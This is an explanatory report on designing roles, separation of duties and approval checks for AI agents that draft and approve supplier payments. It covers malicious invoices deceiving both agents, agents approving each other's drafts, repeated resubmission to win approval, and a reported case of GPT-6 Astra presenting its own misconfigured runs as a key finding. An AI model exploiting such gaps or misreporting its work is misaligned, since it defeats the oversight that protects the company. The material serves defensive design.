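The payments agent's role has five permissions, two of them high-risk, and neither of the agent's two tasks needs both high-risk permissions. The company should therefore split the role in two, one for payment drafting and one for supplier queries, each with a blast radius of 1/7. The split would achieve nothing if the company's software kept both roles active all the time.

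Splitting roles further soon stops being worthwhile. Luo and colleagues, who derived roles automatically from experiments, found that having too few roles caused tasks to fail or gave agents too many permissions, but that the benefit of adding more soon levelled off. If the company split invoice matching into one role for invoices and another for purchase orders, the blast radius would stay at zero, but an agent with only one of those roles active could no longer compare the two documents.

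## Separation of duties: the rule and how roles enforce it

A role with few permissions limits the damage one party can do, but it may still let that party commit fraud alone. Separation of duties guards against this by requiring at least two parties to complete a sensitive operation. In the payments example, it determines who may approve and release the payments the agent drafts.

### What the rule is for

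Businesses used the rule long before they had computers. *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments* (Botha and Eloff, 2001) gives the traditional example of a cheque that needs two signatures, and describes the rule's aim as preventing fraud and errors.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) traces the rule's first appearance in computer security to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), who called it "separation of privilege". They credited Roger Needham with observing that a two-key lock is more robust than a one-key lock, because "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Prompt injection is a deception of this kind. If a malicious invoice misleads the agent drafting a payment, the payment still needs approval from a separate person or agent.

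Clark and Wilson (1987), whose purchasing example Li and colleagues use, gave a second reason. A computer can check that an invoice matches an order in its files, but not whether the goods arrived. Clark and Wilson therefore wanted companies to divide each operation into parts and assign each part to a different person. In their example, the parts are placing the order, checking the invoice against it, confirming that the goods have arrived, and authorising payment. An employee who invents an order then needs someone else to confirm that the goods arrived.

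Two people can still commit fraud together, but separation of duties assumes that collusion is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone (Missouri Office of Administration, *CC Separation of Duties*). To make collusion even less likely, Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests.

The rule can allow one person to do more than one step. Li and colleagues define it with a set of *n* permissions and a number *k*, and require that any group of users who together hold all *n* permissions has at least *k* members. For the four steps in the purchasing example, they suggest at least three people, with different people placing the order and authorising payment.

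### Why least privilege is not enough

A role can satisfy least privilege and still break separation of duties. Suppose the company wants one party to handle all invoices under $500 and creates a "small payments" role for the job. A second role, "purchasing support", has more high-risk permissions:

| Role | High-risk permissions | Blast radius | Can its holder send money alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
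| Small payments | Draft payment, approve payment, release payment | 3/7 | Yes |
| Purchasing support | Create supplier, draft payment, email outside the company, export ledger | 4/7 | No |

The small payments role contains exactly the permissions its job requires, so a review for excess permissions would find nothing to remove. But its holder can pay a false invoice without anyone else's involvement. The purchasing support role is too broad for most jobs, and its holder could leak the company's accounts but can't pay anyone without help.

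### Static and dynamic rules

The role-based standard has two forms of the rule. Both start with a set of conflicting roles, *rs*, and a number *n* of at least 2. The static form restricts which roles an administrator may assign. With *roles*(*u*) for all the roles of user *u*, including inherited ones, it requires for every user that

|*roles*(*u*) ∩ *rs*| < *n*

The dynamic form restricts which roles a user may switch on together. With *roles*(*s*) for the active roles in session *s*, it requires for every session that

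|*roles*(*s*) ∩ *rs*| < *n*

In the payments example, the company can divide the work into four roles, each of which inherits the three reading permissions from the accounts reader role:

| Role | High-risk permissions |
|---|---|
| Supplier maintenance | Create supplier, change supplier bank details |
| Payment drafting | Draft payment |
| Payment approval | Approve payment |
| Payment release | Release payment |

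Under a static rule with *n* = 2, nobody may have more than one of these roles, so the company needs four parties. The agent can have payment drafting but no other role in the set. Maria, whose clerk roles combine drafting with supplier maintenance, has to give one up. The finance director, who holds all ten permissions, already breaks the rule before the company adds any agent.

A small finance team might not have a separate person for each of the four payment roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a rule under which no one may hold three of the four roles in a purchasing department. With *n* = 3, two people can cover the payments work with two roles each, but the limit is the same for every pair of roles, so one of them could both draft and approve payments. With *n* = 4, one person could draft, approve and release a payment, and only supplier maintenance would need somebody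 else. The company can prevent this by adding rules for particular pairs. If it keeps *n* = 3 and separates payment approval from both drafting and supplier maintenance, a two-person team can divide the work in only one way, with one person maintaining suppliers and drafting payments and the other approving and releasing them.

Dynamic rules are more flexible than static ones, which can block a lot of legitimate work, as Noyan's forbidden pairs did. Ferraiolo and colleagues describe an employee who is both a cashier and a cashiers' supervisor. The employee has to drop the cashier role, which closes their own drawer, before correcting another cashier's drawer as supervisor. Similarly, Maria could have both the payment drafting and payment approval roles, as long as she never had both active in one session.

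This restriction does not stop Maria from paying a false invoice. She can draft the payment, log out, log in again with the approval role active, and approve her own draft. Li and colleagues conclude that dynamic rules don't enforce separation of duties at all. Each session belongs to a single user, so an operation that needs two users takes at least two sessions, and a rule about one session can't control it. They see dynamic rules as a form of least privilege, because such rules limit what a user can do at one time. Ferraiolo and colleagues also give least privilege as a reason for dynamic rules. They refer to roles active "within or across a user's sessions", but their formal definition applies to each session separately. Even a rule that applied to all of Maria's open sessions together would not stop her from drafting the payment in one session, closing it, and approving the payment in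 the next.

### Rules that depend on history

A third kind of rule depends on what each party has already done to a particular payment. Maria may draft and approve payments, but she may not approve one she drafted. If her colleague David has the same two roles, they can approve each other's drafts, and the company needs only two people for both jobs.

The system has to keep a record, *H*, of entries (*u*, *b*, *x*), each of which means that user *u* has performed step *b* on payment *x*. Let *X* be the list of pairs of steps that one party may not combine. User *u* may perform step *a* on payment *x* only if

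(*u*, *b*, *x*) ∉ *H* for every step *b* such that {*a*, *b*} ∈ *X*

This resembles Muruaga's check on sequences of actions, except that the record is attached to the payment and is kept after a session ends. Simon and Zurko introduced the term "history-based" for such rules in *Separation of duty in role-based environments* (1997). Older papers call them "dynamic separation of duties", which is also the standard's name for its session rule. A company buying software that promises "dynamic" separation should therefore ask which of the two rules the software enforces.

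History also matters when people change jobs. Li and colleagues describe Bob, who orders some goods, loses the permission to order, and then gains the permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order without breaking a static rule, because he never held both permissions at once. The company could finish or cancel all of Bob's open orders before giving him the new permission, or check the history of each order.

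*Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC* (Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that enforces separation of duties across sessions. Each rule applies to a "business context", which can be a single transaction or something much wider, such as all of a bank's branches during one audit period. Within that context, the system records every permitted action that a rule covers, including who took it and in which role. A cashier who becomes an auditor mid-year therefore can't audit that year's cash. The system deletes the record once the final step is complete.

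Chadwick and colleagues' tax refund example shows why roles alone are too coarse. A clerk prepares a refund cheque, two managers each decide whether to approve it, a third manager combines their decisions, and a second clerk issues or cancels the cheque. The process needs five people but only two roles. A rule about conflicting roles can't stop one manager from approving twice, because both approvals use the same role. Chadwick and colleagues instead forbid the same person from using the approval permission twice on one refund.

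The company has to choose the context carefully. If it keeps a history only for each payment, someone could change a supplier's bank details in March and approve a payment to the new account in April. The payment did not exist in March, so its history would not include the change. The company should also keep a history for each supplier, and could bar whoever changed the bank details from approving or releasing payments to that supplier for the next 90 days.

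### When exclusive roles fail

Static rules are fairly simple to check, but passing the check does not guarantee that duties are separate. Kuhn (1997), in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*, states what the company actually wants as a safety condition. For every sensitive task *t* and every user *u*,

*needed*(*t*) ⊈ *permissions*(*u*)

No user's roles may together contain all the permissions that the task needs. The static rule counts roles rather than permissions, so a user can satisfy the rule but violate this condition, or the reverse, when several roles contain the same permission.

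Suppose the company uses a simpler set of roles, in which one "payment control" role covers both approval and release. It declares payment drafting and payment control mutually exclusive, so nobody may have both. Later, it creates two more roles to cover for absent staff:

| Role | High-risk permissions | Covered by the exclusion rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment drafting | Draft payment | Yes |
| Payment control | Approve payment, release payment | Yes |
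| Holiday approver | Approve payment | No |
| Month-end release | Release payment | No |

An administrator gives the payments agent the roles of payment drafting, holiday approver and month-end release. The agent passes the separation-of-duties check because it has only one of the two mutually exclusive roles, but it can still draft, approve and release a payment by itself. The example is based on one of Kuhn's, in which a user gains the powers of a forbidden role through two other roles.

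Kuhn proves that a static rule ensures safety under complete exclusion, which requires that the task's permissions be divided among mutually exclusive roles and that no permission in an exclusive role appear in any other role. To meet this condition, the company would have to remove the two cover roles and assign a substitute to payment control instead. Partial exclusion is a weaker condition, requiring only that each role in an exclusive pair contain at least one permission that the other lacks. The four roles in the table satisfy partial exclusion, but Kuhn shows that it is necessary and not sufficient for safety.

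Under complete exclusion, two exclusive roles can still share harmless permissions, such as reading invoices, if both inherit them from the same junior role in the hierarchy, such as accounts reader. However, no role may inherit from two exclusive roles. Kuhn points out that a system with exclusive roles therefore can't have a usable "root" role that includes every other role. An administrator would have to abandon the exclusion rule before giving an agent such a role for convenience.

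Li, Bizri and Tripunitara (2004) prove that exclusive roles can make a task require *k* people if and only if no *k* − 1 roles together contain all the task's permissions. Restricting how roles are combined therefore can't enforce a two-person rule when a single role, such as the small payments role, contains all the permissions.

Even where exclusive roles can work, it may still be hard to tell whether a particular set of rules does. Li and colleagues prove that this question is coNP-complete, even for two-person tasks and rules about pairs of roles, which means that no known method answers it quickly in every case. Programs for solving such logical problems often work well in practice, and the payments example is tiny. A company with a two-person rule can also avoid the question by checking whether any one user's combined permissions cover the task. It has to repeat the check whenever an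 administrator adds a permission to a role, since that can break the separation without changing anybody's roles.

Kuhn's condition also depends on a complete list of sensitive tasks. Paying a false invoice takes three permissions, but diverting a legitimate payment may take only one. Someone who changes a supplier's bank details can wait for colleagues to draft, approve and release the next payment, which will go to the new account unless one of them notices the change. Roles can't divide a task that needs only one permission, so the company would have to split "change supplier bank details" into one permission to propose a change and another to confirm it, and give them to different parties.

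### Copied agents and fresh sessions

All these rules identify a party by an account or a session. This works reasonably well for employees, because each person normally has one account. But a company can create a second payments agent in minutes by giving the same model and instructions a new account, and the rules would treat the two agents as separate parties.

Suppose Maria is responsible for the payments agent, which has the payment drafting role. When approvals pile up, she asks for a copy of the agent, and an administrator gives the copy's account the payment approval role. The first agent then drafts a payment, and the copy tries to approve it.

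| Rule | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The roles of each account | Allowed: each account has one role from the set |
| Dynamic | The active roles in each session | Allowed: each session has one active role |
| History by account | The accounts that have acted on this payment | Allowed: the accounts are different |
| History by responsible person | The people behind each action | Refused: Maria is behind both |

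Under the first three rules, Maria's two agents count as two parties, though there is arguably only one. If Maria wanted to steal from the company, she could tell one agent to draft a false payment and the other to approve it.

New sessions cause a similar problem even when there is only one account. An agent that holds both roles can easily close one session and open another, so a dynamic rule barely slows it down. Starting a new session for each role stops the agent from carrying bank details into an email, but it does not separate duties. If the system stores the agent's history by session, starting a new session also erases that history.

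Chadwick and colleagues found the same weakness with human users. Their system could link a person's actions only if the person had the same identifier every time. The sign-on system Shibboleth gave users a new identifier each session. Organisations that worked together also often knew the same person by different names, so somebody could act as a clerk under one identity and as an auditor under another. Chadwick and colleagues addressed this by linking all of a person's identifiers to one local identity and applying the rule to that identity.

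For agents, the equivalent is to link every account and session to the people responsible for it. Let *resp*(*a*) be the set of people behind action *a*: whoever performed it, whoever asked an agent to perform it, and whoever owns the agent or can change its instructions. For two steps *a* and *b* that the company wants to keep apart on the same transaction, the rule is

*resp*(*a*) ∩ *resp*(*b*) = ∅

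The agent's ownership record and the tokens that name its user may already contain much of the necessary information. The system has to store the owner's and user's names at the time of each action. Otherwise, Maria could draft a payment through her agent, transfer the agent to David, and then approve the payment herself.

Companies may not expect it, but the rule prevents Maria from approving payments that her own agent drafts. Her review might well catch the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect against misconduct by Maria. David can approve the payments if he has no control over the agent. If one engineer maintains the instructions of every agent in the company, no two agents count as separate parties, whoever officially owns them. Even with different owners, it's uncertain whether a second agent's approval adds any protection, because the same malicious invoice might deceive both agents.

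The history must also follow the underlying transaction when its reference number changes, since a retried request can produce a second draft under a new number. A record that covers only the new number would omit whoever worked on the first draft. Using the supplier's invoice as the reference keeps the two drafts together.

The US control for separation of duties, AC-5 in NIST's catalogue SP 800-53, requires an organisation to identify and document the "duties of individuals" that need separation, and to define access rights that support it. The next control, AC-6, covers least privilege and includes "processes acting on behalf of users". AC-5 doesn't mention such processes, so a company that reads it literally might separate its employees' duties and overlook its agents'. NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to single agents and to groups of agents. Its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays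 for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both adaptations as proposals and offers an outline only for predictive AI.

Two points in NIST's explanation of AC-5 suit agents well. First, violations can span several systems, so if the payments agent works in a purchasing system, the accounts system and the bank's website, the company has to check the agent's roles across all three. Second, the people who administer access should not also administer audits, so whoever creates agents and assigns their owners should not be able to edit the record of who drafted and approved each payment. An agent that can create other agents needs the same restriction.

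## Whether AI agents can check one another

A company could have a second agent approve the payments that the first one drafts. The two agents count as separate parties, even under a rule based on responsibility, if different people own and maintain them. But the second agent adds protection only if it refuses payments that the first one got wrong.

### What a second agent adds

Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents*, part of its Cloud Adoption Framework, recommends separate agents when work crosses a security or compliance boundary. A breach of one agent then stays within that agent's permissions. The guidance adds that financial services often require "one agent to prepare transactions while another validates them".

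Suppose the company has one agent draft payments, another approve them, and a person release them. An attacker who takes over only one of the agents can draft a false payment or approve one, but not both. If a single agent had both roles, one malicious invoice could lead it to draft and approve a false payment.

A second party also helps when nobody is attacking. The Missouri Office of Administration notes that a second operator often catches mistakes that the first made or missed. An approving agent could compare every invoice with its order line by line, which a busy clerk might do only for the largest invoices.

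Microsoft also warns against using more agents than necessary, because each one adds credentials to protect, data handoffs between agents, cost and delay. Roles such as planner and reviewer don't always need separate agents, since one agent can often play both with different instructions. That may be fine for improving a report, but an agent that switches from "drafter" to "approver" instructions under the same account is still one party. For payments, the company would need two agents with different permissions.

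### Approvals that pass between agents

Separation of duties assumes that people can't approve their own requests, but agents can do so "by routing through each other", according to an industry analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026). Suppose the company has two agents that can both draft and approve payments, and its only rule is that neither may approve its own drafts. Each agent could then approve everything the other drafts. Two dishonest clerks could do the same, but they would have to trust each other and risk their jobs. The agents wouldn't need to conspire, because instructions to clear the backlog by Friday would give both the same reason to be lenient.

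It is worse if the drafter controls how often it asks. A language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose the approver wrongly accepts a particular false payment 5% of the time, and the drafter can submit it ten times. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one approval is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Ordinary software can prevent this by choosing the approver, submitting each draft once and sending refused invoices to a person. Malik and colleagues' network system is stricter, since its agents can't start an approval that needs several people. Even with these controls, the approver still has to read what the drafter wrote.

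### Influence through shared records

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes using agents' permissions to find such influence. Agent *U* "meets" agent *V* if *U* can write to a record that *V* can read, or if the two can exchange messages. A large company could have thousands of these meetings, so Parisel keeps only those in which the two agents' permissions span distant parts of the organisation.

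To measure distance, the company arranges its records in a tree of divisions and subdivisions. For a permission *a* on one record and a permission *b* on another, the distance is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* ÷ 2²ᴰ⁺¹

*D* is the level of the smallest division that contains both records, with the whole company at level 0. *F* is a factor from 1 to 2, set by the sensitivity of the more sensitive record. Records in the same small team are therefore close together, and the distance quadruples with each level up the tree. Two permissions on the same record have a distance of zero.

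When *U* and *V* meet through a shared record, the potential influence of *U* on *V* is

Φ(*U* → *V*) = the largest *d*(*a*, *b*), for any *a* that lets *U* write and any *b* that lets *V* read

If they can exchange messages, the calculation covers all the permissions of both agents. Parisel treats messages as two-way because an agent that only receives tasks can still influence the sender through its replies. The influence graph has an arc from *U* to *V* if the agents meet and

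Φ(*U* → *V*) ≥ *θ*

where *θ* is a threshold that the company chooses. Parisel's worked example sets it at 0.21875, the distance between highly sensitive records in Finance and Engineering, two divisions at level 2.

Suppose the payments company has the same structure, with Purchasing as another division beside Finance. Payment drafts have a sensitivity factor of 1.75, as wire transfers do in Parisel's example, and no other record involved is more sensitive. The drafter can write only payment drafts, and the two agents can't exchange messages. The result then depends on what the approver reads:

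| What the approver reads | Potential influence | Arc from drafter to approver? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment drafts only | 0 | No |
| Drafts, invoices and supplier records, all in Finance | 1.75 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.055 | No |
| The same records, plus purchase orders in Purchasing | 1.75 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.219 | Yes |

The approver that reads only drafts depends entirely on the drafter's account of each invoice, yet it scores zero. The approver that can compare drafts with purchase orders is harder to mislead, but it is the only one with an arc. The formula measures how widely the agents' permissions reach, which is a poor guide to how easily one agent can sway the other. Parisel leaves activity at the shared record to local controls, such as least privilege. The company could lower the threshold to 0.05 to catch the second case, but it would also have to review many other pairs of agents within Finance.

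The graph is more useful for finding indirect influence. Suppose the drafter and the approver share no records, but both exchange messages with a coordinating agent that has access to sensitive Engineering records. Both connections reach the threshold, so a path runs from the drafter through the coordinator to the approver. A review of only the drafter and the approver would miss this path.

Parisel calls a path of influence from an agent that needs approval to the agent that gives it "decision manipulation". A system that contains such a path fails the paper's test of "least autonomy", even if the company has explicitly permitted each link in the path. Applied strictly, the test would rule out most approvals between agents in distant divisions, because an approver has to read the request and could be influenced by it. It would allow the same approval within Finance as long as the potential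 influence stayed below the threshold.

Parisel offers the method for screening, and a positive result means somebody should review the arrangement. It doesn't prove that one agent has influenced the other or that any harm has occurred. The model also leaves out conditions on approvals and the order of actions. The paper demonstrates the method only on an invented company, and Parisel leaves the precision of the screening to future work.

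### One document that deceives both agents

The graph covers influence between agents, so it leaves out a supplier who sends an invoice to both the drafter and the approver. If the invoice contains malicious instructions, both agents may accept them without any contact with each other.

Let *p* be the probability that the invoice deceives the drafter, and *q* the probability that it also deceives the approver once it has deceived the drafter. The false payment gets past both agents with probability *p* × *q*. Suppose each agent alone would fall for the invoice 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, *q* would also be 10%, and only 1% of attacks would succeed. If the agents use the same model with similar instructions, *q* could be close to 100%, and nearly 10% of attacks would succeed, almost as many as with the drafter alone.

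The company can reduce *q* by giving the approver different information. The approver could compare the amount and bank account in the draft with the purchase order and the supplier's record, without opening the invoice. The draft should contain only fixed fields, since a comment box would let the drafter pass on the malicious text. However, an approver that can't see the invoice won't notice if the drafter overlooked a discount. The check also relies on the supplier's record being correct, so neither agent should be able to change bank details.

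### Mistakes that models share

Two agents can also make the same mistake when nobody is trying to deceive them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the second, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

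Buying the approver from a different AI company reduces shared errors only modestly. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy choose the same wrong answer 60.2% of the time if they come from different companies and 62.4% if they come from the same one. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company raises this rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raises it by 7.6.

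Accuracy makes a larger difference on the first leaderboard. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate for models from different companies rises from 60.2% to about 74%. A pair of better models may still be the right choice because they make fewer mistakes, but when both are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong in the same way.

This matters most if the approver reads each invoice afresh and compares its own figure with the draft. Suppose the drafter misreads 20 invoices out of 1,000, and the approver also misreads five of those 20. The software catches any invoice where their figures differ. If both agents get the same wrong figure on 60% of the five invoices, three wrong payments go through. If they do so on a third of them, the expected number is between one and two.

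Even with wrong answers matching 60% of the time when both agents err, the approver in this example stopped 17 of the 20 mistakes. The number of invoices that both agents misread matters at least as much as how often their wrong answers match. If the approver had misread ten of the 20 instead of five, six wrong payments would have gone through. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a company can't use it alone to predict how many mistakes an approver will miss.

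Shared mistakes can also make a drafter look more accurate than it is. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges and counted an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong. If the payments company used its approver to estimate the drafter's error rate, the estimate could therefore be much too low. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of models against known correct answers. The company would need to do this with its own invoices anyway, because exam results from older models are only a rough guide to payments.

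### Preference for their own work

An AI approver must sometimes choose between an agent's work and a person's. If it favours its own model's work, using a more capable model may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Self-preference is not always a bias, because the model's own answer may be better, but on professional work that answer may well be worse than a person's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

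Models can also misinterpret their own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token budget, the amount of text they could process, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer that accepted this interpretation would have approved a false conclusion, even if every number in the report was right.

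Suppose the drafter prepares a payment of $2,000, but Maria's colleague David finds that part of the delivery is missing and proposes paying $1,600. An approver that runs on the same model as the drafter might favour the $2,000 draft. These studies don't establish that it would, because another agent's draft is not quite the approver's own work, but the finding that models overrate others from the same provider is a reason to worry. The risk should be smaller when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a bank account matches the one on file, but the company doesn't need a language model for that comparison.

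### An agent, a fixed rule or a person

Fixed rules in ordinary software can check that the account on an invoice matches the supplier's record, that the amount matches the order and that the company hasn't already paid. These checks give the same result each time, and persuasive wording in the invoice can't change it. Jing found that separating proposal, approval, execution and audit, with fixed rules for approval, cut the success rate of harmful actions from 98.3% to 7.7%, although much of the last gain came from a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach.

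A rule depends on the accuracy of the records it checks. If an employee has invented an order, an invoice that matches it will pass. The person who maintains the rule should have no control over the drafter. Otherwise Maria, who owns the drafter, could change the rule to let a false payment through.

A person can find out things that aren't in the computer, for example by phoning the supplier or going to the warehouse. But people are prone to consent fatigue, and Tech Times lists rubber-stamp oversight among the reasons biased AI grading is hard to correct.

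| Approver | Best suited to | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|
| Second agent | Reading explanations and spotting unusual invoices in large numbers | The same text deceives both agents, or they make the same mistake |
| Fixed rule | Exact matches, spending limits and duplicate payments | The records are false, or the case needs judgement |
| Person | Disputes and facts outside the computer | The person is rushed, or colludes with whoever drafted the payment |

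Some companies already choose the approver by the size of the transaction. The documentation for Fireblocks, a digital asset platform, describes a process for large amounts in which people start, approve and sign each transaction. Smaller transactions that still need human verification go through a partly automated process, and a fully automated one is commonly used for internal transactions. The amount alone is not enough for the payments company to go by, because an attacker can send many small invoices. A person should also check the first payment to a new bank account, even if it is only $200.

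The payments company could combine all three. A fixed rule would check every draft, and a second agent would read those that passed and stop any that looked wrong. David would approve payments above $5,000 and any payment to a new account. The second agent should not be able to override the rule or David. An attacker who took over that agent could then delay legitimate payments and disable one check, but couldn't get a payment past the other two.

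David may still relax because he assumes the agent has found any problems. The software could hide the agent's verdict until he has decided. No human would approve payments under $5,000 to known accounts, so the company would be relying on whoever maintains the rule. The Missouri Office of Administration requires agencies that can't separate roles to compensate with other controls, such as more auditing. David could check a random sample of the small payments each week, including whether the goods arrived.

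### Testing the approvers

None of these studies had one agent approve payments drafted by another. A test could use many drafts for which researchers already know the right decision. Most should be correct, since most real invoices are. The rest should include honest mistakes, payments prompted by malicious invoices, and payments for made-up orders.

The researchers would then submit identical drafts to five approvers:

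- an agent that uses the drafter's model
- an agent that uses another company's model
- an agent that uses another company's model but can't open the invoices
- a fixed rule
- a person with a normal day's workload

The workload matters because people who see only ten drafts, and know that some are false, will be unusually careful. The researchers should run each agent several times on every draft, since its answers may vary. They should record how many bad payments each approver accepts, how many good ones it refuses and how long it takes.

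To measure the effect of shared mistakes, they should also give each agent bad drafts from other sources, with errors that are equally hard to spot. If the agent that shares the drafter's model misses 20% of the drafter's mistakes but only 5% of comparable mistakes by people, it is a poor check on that drafter, though a fairly good approver in general. If an agent using another company's model misses 5% of both, changing the model has solved that problem. Comparing the two agents that use another company's model would show how much protection comes from keeping the approver away from the invoice.

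The test needs many bad drafts to support a decision about money. If an approver catches all 30 bad drafts in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. If it catches all 300 in a larger test, the rate is probably below 1%, at least for attacks and mistakes like those tested. If an agent reaches that level and lets through no more bad payments than David does, the company could reasonably let it approve small payments that have passed the fixed rule. If it mostly catches drafts that the rule would have stopped anyway, the company doesn't need a second agent.

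## Designing roles for a new agent

Someone has to decide which permissions belong in the payments agent's role before the company can split that role or keep it separate from an approver's. This decision is the first part of role engineering, the work of designing, testing and revising roles. The designer can start from a description of the job, from records of which permissions people or agents have held or used, or from experiments that remove tools and check whether the agent still succeeds.

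### Starting from the job

Coyne (1996), in *Role Engineering*, treated the design of roles as a form of requirements engineering, in which designers establish what an organisation needs before they configure any software. They begin by listing activities as pairs of a verb and an object, such as "authorize payment". For the payments agent, Coyne's steps could go like this:

| Step | Result for the payments agent |
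|---|---|
| List the activities | Read invoice, check order, draft payment, question supplier |
| Group the activities that one party will perform | Checking and drafting; checking and questioning |
| Name each group with a noun | Payment drafter; supplier correspondent |
| Describe each role in a sentence or two | "Drafts a payment for each invoice that matches its order" |
| Remove duplicate roles | The two roles differ, so both stay |
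| Find the fewest permissions each role needs | Three reading permissions and "draft payment"; three reading permissions and "email outside the company" |
| Simulate the work with only those permissions | Process last month's invoices in a test system |

The designer then turns the company's security policy into constraints, such as a rule that nobody may both draft and approve payments. Next, the designer arranges the roles in a hierarchy, which here lets both roles inherit the three reading permissions from accounts reader.

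A manager who lists activities from memory may well forget the unusual ones. *A Scenario-driven Role Engineering Process for Functional RBAC Roles* (Neumann and Strembeck, 2002) describes a more systematic method based on scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how somebody uses a system. Security engineers write the scenarios with people who know the work, such as a nurse or a hospital clerk. For each step they record a permission, which consists of an operation and the object it acts on. They then combine scenarios into tasks, and tasks into a "work profile", which serves as a first version of the role.

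In a scenario for a mismatched invoice, the payments agent opens the invoice and the order, looks up the supplier's address and emails the supplier a question. These steps need the three reading permissions and "email outside the company", but not "draft payment". Every permission comes from a step, so the designer can explain why the role contains it and has no reason to include one that no scenario uses.

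Neumann and Strembeck designed the method for functional roles, which are based on the work to be done, rather than organisational roles, which change with the company's hierarchy. Functional roles suit agents well, since an agent has no natural place in a hierarchy. The paper mentions autonomous agents among the parties that might carry out a scenario.

However, the method requires designers to write down the exact sequence of steps, and an agent chooses its own. The payments agent might look for a supplier's address in the order or in old emails instead of the supplier record. The role doesn't have to allow every route the agent might try, as long as it allows one acceptable route that works.

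The scenarios should also include cases in which the agent should stop. When an invoice lists a new bank account, the agent should pass the invoice to a person as its last step, so its role doesn't need permission to change bank details. A designer who only asked how clerks handle such invoices might add that permission.

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP01 Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria* advises companies to write a job description for every agent, which it calls the simplest control available and the one companies most often skip. The description should cover the agent's purpose, the people who depend on it, how independently it may act, measurable targets, topics outside its scope, and what happens when it can't handle a request. Both technical and business staff should sign it.

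An agent's job description helps the designer define its role. If the payments agent is only meant to observe and report, the accounts reader role is enough. If changing bank details is out of scope, the designer can leave that permission out of the agent's ceiling. AWS suggests enforcing the scope with filters on the topics an agent may discuss. For payments, the accounts system should enforce it too, since a text filter may miss a request with unusual wording.

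### Mining roles from existing permissions

*Fast Exact and Heuristic Methods for Role Minimization Problems* (Ene, Horne and colleagues, 2008) points out that designing roles from the job is expensive because it takes a great deal of staff time. Role mining instead starts from the permissions that people already hold, and a computer looks for a set of roles that would reproduce them.

Vaidya, Atluri and Guo (2007), in *The role mining problem*, defined the task formally. Let *UPA* ⊆ *U* × *P* be the set of pairs (*u*, *p*) in which user *u* holds permission *p*. The computer has to find the smallest set of roles *R*, together with a user assignment *UA* and a permission assignment *PA*, such that

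(*u*, *p*) ∈ *UPA* if and only if, for some role *r* in *R*, (*u*, *r*) ∈ *UA* and (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA*

The roles must give every user exactly the permissions they had before. *Constrained Role Mining* (2012) expresses this condition as a product of tables, where multiplying a users-by-roles table by a roles-by-permissions table must give the original users-by-permissions table.

Suppose four employees have these permissions, where 1 means that the employee holds the permission:

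| Employee | Three reading permissions | Draft payment | Create supplier, change bank details | Email outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maria | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three roles are enough for the four employees. The first table below assigns employees to roles, and the second assigns permissions to roles.

| Employee | Role 1 | Role 2 | Role 3 |
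|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maria | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| Role | Three reading permissions | Draft payment | Create supplier, change bank details | Email outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Role 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Role 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Maria has roles 1 and 2, which together give her the permissions in her row of the original table. Two roles would not be enough to reproduce the whole table, because any role that lets Ana draft payments can contain only permissions that Ana holds. It can't also provide Ben's supplier permissions or Chloe's email, and Ben and Chloe can't get those permissions from a shared role either.

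Larger tables are much harder. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) credits the 2007 paper with showing that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Even guaranteeing an answer close to the minimum is hard. This difficulty matters less in practice. Ene and colleagues found the smallest set of roles for all nine of their realistic test cases, and simplifying the problem was enough to solve seven of them. A faster approximate method produced, on average, 2% more roles than the minimum.

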